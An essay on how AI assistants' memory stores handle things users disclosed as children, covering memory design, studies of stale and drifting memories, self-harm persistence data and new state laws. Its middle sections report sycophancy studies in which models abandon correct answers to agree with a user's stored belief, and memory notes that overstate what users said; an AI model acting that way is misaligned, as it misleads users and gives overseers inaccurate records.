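# Should an AI assistant forget or reinterpret what a user told it as a child?

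## How an assistant comes to hold a childhood disclosure

The first versions of AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini began every conversation with no record of earlier ones. The large companies have since added a memory feature that records what a user says and uses it in later conversations, so someone who mentions in March that she is a vegetarian need not mention it again in June. These records can last for years, and some began when the user was a child.

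A childhood disclosure is something a user told an assistant, about herself or someone else, before turning 18, the age at which most countries begin to treat a person as a legal adult. Companies have hardly had to decide what to do with such a disclosure once the user grows up. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so a child who tried it at 14 in its first weeks is only now turning 18, and the memory feature came later.

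A hypothetical girl who is 14 in 2026 tells an assistant four things: that she is allergic to penicillin, that she has been skipping meals, that she hates her father, and that an uncle abused her. In 2034 she will be 22. A doctor would still want to know about the allergy, although childhood allergies can fade. The skipped meals may have been a bad month or the start of an illness. Her hatred of her father was a feeling, and he never agreed to be part of anyone's records. What she said about her uncle is an accusation of a crime, and her growing up does not make it less true.

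### From a chat to an answer

An assistant uses a language model to generate a reply from a stretch of text, called the input. How the model replies depends on its model weights, which are numbers produced by training and are the same for everyone who uses that model. A memory feature changes the input rather than the weights. Before the model answers, other software looks up what the company has stored about the user and adds some of it to the input alongside the question. The company keeps this memory store, which consists of saved chats, facts, summaries and the indexes for searching them, outside the model.

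Suppose a 14-year-old girl asks an assistant whether she can take her brother's leftover antibiotics, and mentions that penicillin once gave her hives. The company saves the transcript in her account. During the chat or some time after it, the assistant also writes a short note, perhaps "Is allergic to penicillin", which the software stores separately. This note is a derived memory, meaning a fact, summary or profile entry in the assistant's words rather than the user's. Eight years later, she asks what a dentist is likely to prescribe for an abscess. The software searches what it has stored about her for anything relevant, finds the note and adds it to the model's input, a step called retrieval. The assistant uses the note to warn her that amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin. Using stored information about a user to shape an answer is called personalization.

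The note omits the hives and the brother mentioned in the chat, and possibly the fact that the speaker was 14. These omissions matter little for an allergy, but "hates her father", with no age or date attached, is a much worse description of a woman of 22.

The store and the weights are separate, so a company can delete the note without changing the weights, or replace the model without losing the note. By age 22, the woman will probably have used many successive models with the same store, and a later one may well infer more from an old transcript than the model that first received it. Her words enter the weights only if the company also trains a model on her chats, which in ChatGPT depends on a different setting.

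### What ChatGPT keeps

ChatGPT is the natural example because children use it more than any other AI assistant. In March 2026, the US nonprofit Common Sense Media surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17. 40% named ChatGPT as the AI they used most, and 24% named one of Google's products (*AI Use by Tweens and Teens*, 2026).

According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, an answer can draw on past chats, saved memories, standing instructions the user has typed in, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. Most childhood disclosures will be in past chats and saved memories, and in a summary that the software compiles.

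Each saved memory holds a detail that the user asked ChatGPT to remember or that ChatGPT picked out as useful. OpenAI stores saved memories separately from the chats, so if the girl deletes the conversation about her uncle, a saved memory that ChatGPT made from it can remain.

The chat history consists of the past conversations themselves. With the relevant setting on, ChatGPT can use information from those conversations even if it never saved a memory about them. OpenAI sets no separate storage limit on what ChatGPT can reference this way, so it does not lose access to an old chat simply because the user has had eight years of newer ones.

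The memory summary belongs to a newer version of the feature, which OpenAI calls improved memory. The software continually updates a broad overview of the user instead of keeping a fixed list of entries. Users can read the summary and type corrections into it, but OpenAI warns that it may leave out details that ChatGPT can still use. A woman who opens her summary at 22 and finds no mention of her uncle therefore cannot be sure that ChatGPT no longer uses what she told it about him.

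ChatGPT looks for past context only when that context is likely to improve the response, and it may also use what it finds to word a web search. A list of sources sometimes appears beneath an answer, with links to the old chat or entry that contributed to it, though OpenAI says the list may be incomplete. The user therefore sees only part of what is stored and only some of the times it affects an answer.

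Other companies make different choices, and Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* compares several of them. Apple handles requests on the user's device when it can, which limits how much history it can retain for personalization. Meta reserves the right to use conversations with its assistant to personalize content and advertising across its services, but says it does not base ads on conversations about health, politics or religion. Many services let users see and delete individual memories. On minors, Axios reports only that some chatbots, which it does not name, have separate rules for children's data. This is weak evidence for any general claim about how the industry treats what a child has said.

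### What the software writes down

OpenAI's help page explains where memories go but not what they typically contain. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined real memories. The study relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. The researchers used the online platform Prolific to recruit 80 ChatGPT users, who obtained their own histories and donated them. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. About 63% came from Europe and 34% from the United States.

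ChatGPT saves a memory by calling an internal tool named "bio", and each call leaves a trace in the exported data. The researchers searched for these traces and matched each one to the user message that triggered it. They recovered 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the 80 people.

Only 84 of those entries, or 4%, followed a message in which the user asked ChatGPT to save something, with a word such as "remember" or "store". ChatGPT wrote the other 96% without being asked. The count comes from a keyword search, which would miss requests in unusual wording, but such requests would have to be very common to change the result much. In practice, people add to their memory store by talking, mostly without deciding to save anything.

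Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label every entry using the GDPR's definitions. It marked 28% as containing personal data and 7% as containing data from the special categories that the law protects more strictly, such as health, sexual orientation and religious belief. Health was by far the most common of these, and 35% of participants with memories had some health information stored. The researchers point out that OpenAI's documentation had described the system as trained not to record sensitive details unless the user asks.

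The 28% is a rough estimate, since human annotators agreed with GPT-4o's labels on only 73% of a sample of 100 entries. The GDPR also defines personal data as any information that relates to an identifiable person, which, read literally, would cover nearly everything stored under a named account. The figure is better understood as the share of entries that explicitly mention a personal detail, such as a name, a job or an illness.

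The labels for psychological content are more reliable, with 93% agreement between people and the model. By these labels, 52% of the entries recorded something about the user's state of mind, and 97% of the participants with memories had at least one such entry. One recorded a fear of failure over major career decisions. Desires appeared in 73% of the psychological entries, intentions in 16% and emotions in 14%. Dash and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT favours a person's lasting characteristics over passing states, in line with OpenAI's stated aim. That rule is sensible for adults, but a fourteen-year-old's desires and intentions are much less safe to treat as lasting.

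Most entries were faithful to what the user had said. GPT-4o, this time as a judge, rated 77% of them as stated or paraphrased from the user's own words, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. The weak ones tend to go slightly beyond what the user said. One participant asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. It could similarly turn "I hate my dad", typed by a child after a quarrel, into an entry about a hostile relationship with her father.

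It is uncertain how far these findings apply to children. Prolific enrols adults, so the study contains no direct evidence of what ChatGPT writes about a 14-year-old. It also covers only the entries the bio tool wrote, not the newer version's continually updated summary, which draws on whole conversations. To estimate what broader collection would yield, the researchers had other models imitate ChatGPT's note-taking on thousands of messages, most of which had produced no saved memory. The share of notes with personal data rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%, and the share with psychological content from 52% to between 55% and 59%. The researchers had already removed messages without personal content from that set, which probably inflates the rise.

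### How much children confide

The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, but many children start younger. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026), which presents a Common Sense Media survey of 1,211 children aged 9 to 17, reports that 36% of American 9-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds have used one. Nearly half of teenagers use AI in their free time at least weekly.

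Most of this use is for homework and amusement, but a good part of it is personal. In the March survey, Common Sense Media found that 57% of the children who use AI had asked it about their health or body, and 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. Since 86% of all the children surveyed use AI, that 37% works out to nearly a third of Americans aged 9 to 17. Older children confide in it more often. Among those who use AI, 48% of 16- and 17-year-olds had talked to it about their feelings, compared with 29% of 9- to 12-year-olds. Only 5% of all the children surveyed would take their feelings to a chatbot first, and most would go to a trusted adult or a friend.

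Surveys elsewhere found similar results, though they mix minors with young adults. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* covers a poll of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland. Nearly half had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot.

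In the United States, the share of people aged 12 to 21 who had turned to a chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed rose from 13.1% to 19.2% in a year, according to two RAND surveys reported in its *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). *By the Numbers* (2026), a research digest from the Center for Deployment Psychology, reports that 63.3% of them had told nobody about using a chatbot in this way. Some may have told a parent or a friend about the trouble itself, so the figure does not measure how many had confided only in a chatbot.

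Parents seem least likely to notice when teenagers use AI companions for emotional support. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,489 posts about young people's use of AI companions from teenagers' forums on Reddit with 139 from parents' forums. Teenagers most often described emotional support and advice, in 31% of their posts, while parents wrote most about romantic and sexual use. Berkane and colleagues suggest that a complaint about a fight with a friend leaves no sign outside the chat and looks unremarkable even to someone who reads it. People who post on Reddit are not a representative sample of families, and the sample of parents' posts is small. Still, if the pattern is real, the company's servers may hold the only written record of some childhood disclosures.

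Some of what children confide in an assistant is not saved to its memory. Children can use ChatGPT without an account, and Common Sense Media found that 44% of those who use AI do so on a school computer or tablet and 26% on a shared family device. Many of the youngest must also be using someone else's account or have given a false age, since the rules exclude them. Companies therefore store some of what children say without any reliable sign that a child said it.

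### What changes at 18

OpenAI, which already treated its younger users as a distinct group, gave them their own version of ChatGPT in August 2026. It places users in this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18 (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). A parent can link an account to the child's, but this does not let the parent read any conversations (*Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*). For a linked teenager, the use of saved memories and the use of chats to improve OpenAI's models are both on by default in most places. The parent can switch off either one.

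One of the four disclosures might also reach a parent while the girl is still 14. If OpenAI's reviewers find signs of disordered eating, they may notify a linked parent of the type of concern without sharing the transcript. Her father could then learn that something is wrong with how she eats, but not what she said about him.

According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, teen protections switch off, the link to a parent's account ends, and the account holder gains full control of the settings. It adds that "Other account settings will not change." OpenAI's page about parental controls, in wording from late November 2026, says that other settings "do not change automatically". Neither description of the transition mentions saved memories, past chats or the memory summary.

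The whole store appears to pass into the adult account unchanged. OpenAI could be handling it in some undocumented way, but there is no sign of that. The user receives notices around the change and may have to verify her age, but nothing in either description suggests that OpenAI asks her what she wants done with the things she said as a child.

A parent's earlier choice can lead an assistant to record an old disclosure as a new memory. Suppose the father had switched off saved memories when she was 14. Her chats would still have stayed in her history. She gains control of the setting at 18 and turns it on for the first time at 22. OpenAI states that when a user turns memory back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats that remain. It could then write an entry about skipped meals, dated the week she turned memory on, from a conversation eight years old.

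### What a company could do instead

Keeping everything is thus the default at ChatGPT, by silence more than by any stated policy. It serves the woman well the next time she needs an antibiotic. For the meals, her father and her uncle it is much less obviously right, and she may not want the same treatment for all three. The possibilities are these:

- The company leaves the record as it is, available to any later answer.
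- It deletes the disclosure. This can happen through expiry, meaning automatic deletion at a set time or age without a request, or through erasure on request, when the person asks for it, often under a legal right. If the company has trained a model on the chat, a full deletion would also call for machine unlearning, a family of methods that try to remove the influence of particular training data from model weights.
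- It seals the disclosure, keeping the record while barring most uses of it and most people from seeing it. The account of the uncle would still exist if she wanted it one day, but the assistant would not bring it into a conversation about a family wedding.
- It keeps the disclosure and reinterprets it, marking or rewriting the entry so that the assistant reads it as something said at a certain age. "Hates her father" would become "At 14, said that she hated her father".

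## How an old disclosure changes answers given years later

How a company should treat the girl's four disclosures depends on how they change the answers she gets as an adult and how likely they are to still be true. Researchers have tested the effect on answers many times since 2025, mostly with invented users. Studies from a different field, which followed teenagers into their twenties, provide evidence on whether the disclosures stay true.

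No study has followed users of one assistant from childhood to adulthood, because the assistants are too new. Any estimate of how a childhood disclosure affects answers eight years later has to combine short experiments on memory with long-term studies of people.

### Routes back into the input

An old disclosure most directly affects a new answer through search. Software converts the new question and each stored memory into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then retrieves the memories whose numbers are closest to the question's. Suppose the woman asks at 22 for help with a toast for her father's sixtieth birthday. The memory "Hates her father" matches well because it is about him, but so does anything kinder she has said about him since, and similarity of topic gives the software no reason to prefer the newer entry. *StaleBench* (2026) measures this problem using real facts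 that changed over the years. When the store held both an old and a current version of the same fact, similarity search favoured the old one 53% of the time, about as often as chance. A commercial assistant may also use dates, which plain similarity search does not.

An entry can also reach the input without matching the user's question. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple, increasingly common design in which software keeps a short list of statements about the user and adds the whole list to the input of every new conversation. If the list mentions a user's hostile relationship with her father, that line will be in the input even when she asks about a rental contract, and it will stay out of the answer only if the model treats it as irrelevant.

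An old disclosure's influence is hardest to trace when it comes through the assistant's own notes, which can change each time the assistant rewrites them. A note that a user "skips meals" at 14 could become "has a difficult relationship with food" at 16 and "has a history of disordered eating" at 19, even though the user said nothing more about it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates the same process with a mild preference that becomes stronger each time the software summarizes it.

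That example is hypothetical, but Liu and Zhao (2026) measured something close to it in *Memory Is a Derivation*. They audited 400 memories that language models had written from long test conversations. About a fifth lacked adequate support even after a search of the earlier conversation. In one case, a woman hoped to set up a sports academy, but the model recorded that she was actively building it.

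Liu and Zhao then followed memories through repeated rounds of rewriting. When Google's open model Gemma rewrote the memories, the share that had shifted the time of an event rose from 8.4% at the start to 69.7% by the fourth round. The share that had changed whether something was planned, uncertain or real rose from 15.8% to 78.1%. Alibaba's Qwen ended above 90% on both. The mix of memories also changed between rounds, so rewriting may not explain the whole rise. Even so, these errors would do the most damage to a childhood disclosure, because what was true of a girl at 14 can be false by the time she is 22.

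Keeping the user's original words seems to avoid much of this drift. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), agents that worked from raw records of earlier tasks scored 76.6, while agents whose software kept rewriting its notes in place scored 43.2. The notes were lessons about how to do tasks rather than facts about a person, so the gap may not be the same size for personal disclosures. It is unclear how well OpenAI's continually updated summary guards against this drift.

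### Memories where they do not belong

Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models 200 test questions, each with a list of memories from unrelated parts of the user's life, and used a separate model to judge whether any of those memories had affected the answer. The median failure rate was 53%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 failed on only 4% of the questions and a reasoning version of Qwen on 91%. The failure rate was highest, at 61%, when memories about education and formative experiences accompanied questions about health. A similar case would be a woman who asks about a stomach ache and gets an answer that brings up her remarks about her school years.

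The rates overstate how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for combinations of memory and question that made models fail, and they counted a question as failed if even one of three attempts went wrong. The differences between models are more informative than the median. So is the effect of shuffling the memories at random among the questions, which cut failures by a factor of 2 to 12. Most irrelevant memories are fairly harmless, and the problems come from those with a superficial connection to the question.

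*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long et al., 2026) compared the same models with and without a memory system on 1,700 questions. Among models that had done well without memory, adding it lowered scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. On questions unrelated to the user's interests, GPT-4o mini scored 99.9 out of 100 for avoiding needless personal references when it had no memories to refer to, and 48 with the memory system Mem0. The memory systems nearly always retrieved something, even when nothing stored was relevant. The models then gave the retrieved memories more than twice as much weight as the question, after an adjustment for length.

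A stricter search reduces the intrusions but also excludes many useful memories. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a filter that admitted only memories above a set level of similarity to the question. Raising that level from 0% to 60% cut the average rate of irrelevant intrusions from 50% to zero, but failures on questions where a memory would have helped rose from 20% to 97%. Having a second model choose the memories was a better compromise, with intrusions down to 31% and failures to use a helpful memory up from 19% to 27%. For the woman of 22, a similarity threshold high enough to keep her father out of unrelated answers could easily keep the penicillin allergy out of answers that need it.

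### Memories that have gone out of date

People seldom announce that an old statement has stopped being true. The woman is more likely to mention that her father is helping her move house than to tell her assistant that she no longer hates him, so the assistant would have to infer the change.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 cases in which a user's later remark made an earlier one out of date. In one, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. The researchers buried both remarks in a long chat history and asked questions that depended on the change. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% correctly. It did much better when asked outright whether the old fact still held, with 92% correct in the simpler cases, where both remarks concerned the same thing. When the question took the old fact for granted, its score in those cases fell to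 30%. Real questions often contain such assumptions, and few people ask an assistant to check whether what it knows about them is current.

The best existing memory system, LightMem, scored only 17.8%. When new information came in, it often found the outdated entry, but it marked only 3.3% of those entries for updating, so both versions stayed in the store. Chao and colleagues built a prototype that checks whether related old entries still hold whenever new information arrives. It raised GPT-4o mini's score from 8.7% to 68%. The result is probably inflated because Chao's team designed both the test and the prototype, but a gain this large suggests that much of the failure comes from how the software manages memory.

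An assistant may recognize that a user has changed and still let old information shape its answer. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes a user who asks for material on Indian classical music theory. The assistant recommends suitable material, then connects it to the user's former interest in Pacific Island texts and rhythms. A woman could similarly get sensible advice about her father's birthday that still assumes she finds him hard to be around.

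An outdated note is more likely to mislead a model when its date is wrong. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, tested four small versions of Qwen on tasks such as booking a meeting room. The input gave the current room and also contained an outdated note naming another. The three larger versions ignored the note when it was clearly old. In the most misleading variant, where the note appeared newer than the current information, the largest version followed it every time. Making the note appear just one day newer was enough to cause this error, but labeling it as a note eliminated the effect.

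These models are far smaller than the ones behind ChatGPT, so the exact rates mean little for its users. The trend is still worrying, because the larger versions read dates more accurately and relied on them more. If ChatGPT saves an old chat as a memory with a new date, a model that sensibly prefers recent information will choose the wrong entry.

### Agreement with a younger self

Memory also affects sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, wrote conversations in which an invented user expresses a mistaken belief, then asked models a related question. They counted how often a model abandoned a correct answer for the one that fitted the user's belief. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

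| What the model had in its input | Moral questions | Science and medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| The full earlier chat | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Notes from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| Notes from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |

Zep, MemOS and Mem0 are memory systems that developers can add to a model. All three harmed the model's answers more than the full chat did. Nearly all of the harm was on moral questions, even though the researchers had chosen dilemmas on which most people agree. Much of what a teenager says about her family is closer to the moral questions than to the scientific ones.

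This is probably because the notes keep the user's claim and drop the assistant's reply. In a further test on the moral questions, Mem0's rate fell only from 43.7% to 42.1% when the assistant had argued back, but to 6.9% when the user had conceded the point. A girl who changes her mind about her father at 17 will probably do it at home or with friends, so the memory store will have no record of it.

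*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations instead. For two weeks, 38 American college students asked a chatbot their ordinary questions. The researchers then compared the personal advice that models gave with and without a memory profile drawn from those chats. The profile increased excessive agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference in GPT-5.1. Two weeks is much shorter than eight years, but the study makes it harder to dismiss the effect as a product of artificial conversations.

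In their own test of sycophancy, Pulipaka and colleagues found a median failure rate of 97.8%, with the same strict counting and deliberately difficult examples as before. GPT-5.2 again did best, at 59%. Companies have since released stronger models, which may do better, but larger models in the test did not reliably do better than smaller ones from the same family.

### How often a childhood disclosure is still true

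This matters partly because what someone says at 14 may no longer be true years later. Self-harm is one of the more serious things a teenager might confide, and most teenagers who report it have stopped by adulthood. Daukantaitė, Lundh and colleagues (2020), in *What happens to young adults who have engaged in self-injurious behavior*, review an Australian study that followed adolescents into adulthood. About 8% had reported self-harm as teenagers, and about 80% of those reported none as young adults. *A Self-Harm Awareness Training Module for School Staff* cites a similar finding that 19% of people who had self-harmed as adolescents were still doing so ten years later.

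A Swiss study also supports this. In *Self-injury from early adolescence to early adulthood*, Steinhoff, Ribeaud and colleagues (2020) asked young people in Zurich at 13, 15, 17 and 20 whether they had injured themselves in the past month. Among those who answered all four times, 17% reported self-injury at one age and 11% at two or more. Each survey covered only one month, so some of those who reported it at one age must have injured themselves at other times too.

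The Australian figure can be used to estimate how often an assistant would be wrong if it treated a teenager's disclosure as still true at 22. The error rate is the share of teenagers with a problem who no longer have it at that age. If 100 women told an assistant at 14 that they were harming themselves, and 20% still do so at 22, the assistant would be wrong about roughly 80 of them.

An assistant that assumes the problem is over is wrong about the other 20, and that mistake may be much more serious. Suppose missing a woman who still harms herself is *k* times as bad as wrongly treating a recovered woman as if she did. Across the 100 women, assuming the problem is current causes 80 units of harm and assuming it is over causes 20*k*, so the first policy is better only if *k* is greater than 4, or in general greater than (1 − *s*)/*s*. When she asks for a recipe, *k* is probably well below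 that threshold, and the assistant can ignore the entry. When she writes at night that she cannot go on, *k* is probably well above it, and the same entry may deserve attention.

The value of *s* is uncertain. The Australian researchers relied on a single question, which misses many cases. Daukantaitė and colleagues cite a Swedish survey in which 17.2% of adolescents reported self-injury when asked one question and 35.6% did so on a detailed questionnaire given on the same occasion. Teenagers who confide in an assistant may also differ from those who answer surveys. And if a woman has talked to her assistant for years without mentioning the problem again, her silence is some evidence that it has passed.

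Each kind of disclosure also needs its own estimate. A rate for self-harm cannot be used for skipped meals or depression, and even less for hatred of a parent. The calculation does not apply to the abuse, because what the girl said about her uncle concerns something that happened, and if it was true when she was 14, it is still true when she is 22.

### When the past still predicts

A problem that usually passes can still strongly predict later risk. In the Zurich study, the odds of self-injury at 20 (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not) were 10.46 times as high among people who had injured themselves at 17 as among those who had not. If, for illustration, 5% of those without that history injured themselves at 20, the rate among those with it would be about 36%. An assistant that assumed everyone with the history still self-injured at 20 would then be wrong nearly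 two times in three, but one that ignored the history would overlook a risk seven times as high.

Daukantaitė and colleagues report that Australians who had harmed themselves as adolescents were more likely at 35 to have depression or anxiety, to be dependent on drugs or alcohol and to be short of money. *Comparison of suicide risk and other outcomes among boys and girls* describes self-harm as one of the strongest predictors of death by suicide. These are associations, but self-harm can help predict later problems even if it didn't cause them. A memory that a user "harmed herself at 14" therefore remains useful to someone assessing a crisis years later. If the memory said only "harms herself", it would probably be false by then, which is a main reason to mark memories with the age at which the user spoke.

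### What long memory does for people

An old disclosure most clearly helps by giving an assistant a fact it would otherwise lack. Liu and Zhao found that removing a valid memory raised failures by 92.8 to 99.5 percentage points on questions that depended on it. This result was largely expected, since the questions required the missing information, but real questions can require it too, as when someone who has forgotten her childhood reaction to penicillin asks about antibiotics. A distorted memory was almost as bad as none, raising failures by 83.8 to 93 points.

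A model can, to some extent, both use relevant memories and leave out irrelevant ones. On the 100 questions that Pulipaka and colleagues designed so that memory would help, Claude Opus 4.5 failed only 2% of the time, and its 18% rate of bringing up irrelevant memories was among the lowest. GPT-4o brought them up slightly less often, at 13%, but failed on 53% of the questions where memory would have helped. Memory can also correct a model. Bensal and colleagues found that when the model had first been wrong and the user's stored belief was right, the memory systems led the model to the right answer on 72–87% of moral questions and 38–43% of scientific ones. The same pull towards the user's view is harmful when what she believed at 14 was wrong.

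There is much less evidence that people benefit from continuity itself. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 adults who used AI companions. Many had confided more over time, partly encouraged by the companions' memory. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a model had classified as relevant to teenagers. They argue that memory gives users a sense of shared history with a companion, which helps explain why a forgotten detail or a change of model can feel like a break in the relationship. The posts described comfort and recognition, but also dependence and grief. Neither study compares people whose assistant remembers them with people whose assistant forgets, so it remains unknown whether a shared past benefits users.

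## Not keeping it: temporary chats and fixed expiry dates

If a company has no record of what a girl told its assistant at 14, the assistant cannot bring it up at the wrong moment when she is 22, or treat it as current. The company can delete what she said on a schedule or never store it, without waiting for her to ask. American lawmakers have recently pushed companies toward doing this for minors, though the two state laws that limit chatbot memory do less than they first appear to.

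### Chats that leave no record

ChatGPT and Gemini both offer a temporary chat, which the user opens before she starts typing. It does not appear in her history or add to what the assistant remembers about her. OpenAI may still keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, and Google set its retention period at 72 hours when it launched its version in 2025.

A temporary chat protects only someone who knows in advance that she is about to say something she may regret. If a 14-year-old girl opens an ordinary chat for help with an essay and is writing about her uncle twenty minutes later, it is too late to make the chat temporary. She would also have to guess what she will mind having shared when she is 22.

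A parent can make the choice for her by switching memory off, but in ChatGPT that still leaves the chats themselves in her history.

### What California proposed and what it enacted

In the summer of 2026 California came close to making deletion the default for every child through SB 1119, or Adam's Law. *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, explains that the bill is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died in 2025. His parents have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide.

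The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) summarizes the June version of the bill, which put children's chatbots into an "ephemeral mode" by default. Within 48 hours, the company would have had to permanently delete the conversation, the logs and anything the child had typed. Only a parent could change this, by consenting to persistent memory.

The enacted law does not include the ephemeral mode. The Assembly amended the bill on August 17 and August 28, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026), and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10 as Chapter 190. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which has no 48-hour rule and no other deadline for deleting ordinary chats. Companies must instead turn off by default "persistent conversational memory," which the law defines as incorporating prior conversations for use in future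 ones. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the memory provisions on July 1.

The law covers companion chatbots. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, think it is likely to cover some general-purpose assistants too, because it defines companion chatbots by whether they can sustain a relationship and meet a user's social needs. A company must either determine each user's age or give everyone the children's protections.

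Some of the details matter for the four disclosures:

- Information necessary for the child's safety does not count as persistent memory. A penicillin allergy probably qualifies, so the assistant could go on using it. Her hatred of her father almost certainly does not.
- For users of 16 and 17, the company may store conversations that the user can reopen, provided it does not build a lasting profile from them. The law also seems to let companies turn memory on by default at this age if they have controls that stop it from reviving risky topics. The drafting is awkward, since the same paragraph requires memory to be off by default, and companies may well read it in their own favor.
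- If a company has notified a parent of a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must preserve the conversations that indicate the risk for at least three years, and it cannot delete the account during that time. The same duty applies if it knows from a child's conversations that she has seriously harmed herself. Skipped meals alone would probably not trigger this, because the law lists disordered eating separately from self-harm elsewhere.

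A bill that would have required everything to be deleted in two days became a law that requires some of the most sensitive things a child can say to be kept for at least three years. One reason to keep these conversations is that families need them to find out what a chatbot told their child.

The larger gap is that the default protects only a "child", meaning someone under 18, and the law has no provision for what happens to her stored chats afterwards. A company could hold four years of conversations that its assistant is not allowed to use, then begin using them on her 18th birthday. This seems to me the most serious flaw in how the law handles childhood disclosures, although it was meant to protect children rather than the adults they become.

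### New York's twelve hours

New York has also limited memory for minors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its law on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026) lists memory among the "unsafe" features that companies may not offer to minors. A chatbot may not use information about a user's health, well-being or personal matters acquired more than twelve hours ago or in any previous session. All four of the girl's disclosures are information of this kind. The restriction applies to every user until the company determines that they are not a minor, and each violation can cost the company up to $25,000.

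Brinsa points out in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026) that New York's rule concerns use and does not ban storage. So in New York, as in California, once the company establishes that the user is an adult, nothing in the law stops the assistant from using what she said at 14.

But New York's rule is much stricter while she is still a child, with no exception for safety and no setting that a parent can change. Brinsa relays an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, in which a child tells a chatbot about a peanut allergy and asks the next day whether a peanut candy bar is safe to eat. The chatbot may have to answer without using what the child said about the allergy. The girl who mentions her reaction to penicillin on Monday and asks about her brother's antibiotics on Wednesday would be in the same position.

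Technology companies opposed the law for broader reasons. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, warned that it could force companies to restrict tutoring and homework help. In *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*, Sepe (2026) argued on behalf of a trade association that the state should regulate chatbots for users under 13 rather than under 18. These groups have an obvious interest in the outcome, and a limit at 13 would leave out most of the teenagers who confide in chatbots. The allergy objection is harder to dismiss, because it follows from the law's text and legislators could have addressed it with an exception like California's.

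Other states may have similar limits. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists 16 chatbot laws enacted before these two and sorts them by type of provision, but it has no category for memory.

Congress is considering a stricter version. The U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), which Senator Edward Markey introduced in March, originally left the time limit to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which would enforce it. An amended text before the Senate sets the limit itself. An assistant could use a minor's personal data only within a session, which would end 12 hours after the minor's last message or three days after the session began, whichever came first. A parent could extend the session to as long as 30 days in total. The company could process what the minor typed for almost no other purpose, so it would have little reason to keep the chats. The Commerce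 Committee approved the bill unanimously on August 5, according to *Senator Markey Celebrates Unanimous Committee Passage of His Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), published by his office, but it is not law. Its limits, too, depend on the user being a minor at the time.

### Ways to set an expiry date

An expiry rule deletes the record, so nothing remains to come back into use at 18. The closest American law has to one is the FTC's rule under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which the agency amended in 2025. A company may keep a child's personal information only as long as reasonably necessary for the specific purpose it was collected for, and never indefinitely. The company must also publish a written policy with a timeframe for deletion.

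COPPA protects children under 13, so the rule does not cover anything the girl said at 14. It also does not set a number of years. A company whose stated purpose is to help a user over the long term could probably defend a long retention period, but not an unlimited one. The FTC has enforced the older version of this requirement. In 2023, it and the Justice Department accused Amazon of, among other things, keeping children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely, and Amazon agreed to pay $25 million. The limit applies to information collected from a child, so it does not obviously lapse when the child grows up, unlike the limits in California and New York.

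A company that wanted a firmer rule could choose among several.

Under a fixed expiry period, the software dates each chat and deletes it after, say, two years. This is easy to explain and audit for chats, but harder for memories derived from them. If the assistant rewrites its summary of a user every month and the clock restarts each time, the summary never expires. The period has to run from the day the child made the remark, so the assistant has to keep that date with every note based on it, even when it rewrites the note. Making sure the deletion reaches every copy is a separate problem.

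**Deletion of everything at 18.** The company keeps the full record of a user's childhood and deletes it when she turns 18. Under California law, phones and app stores will pass an age bracket to apps, and the change from "16 to 17" to "18 and over" could trigger the deletion. How long the company keeps a remark then depends only on when she made it, so something she said at 9 stays for nine years and something she said a month before her 18th birthday stays for a month. Remarks she typed into a parent's account would not expire, because that account already belongs to an adult.

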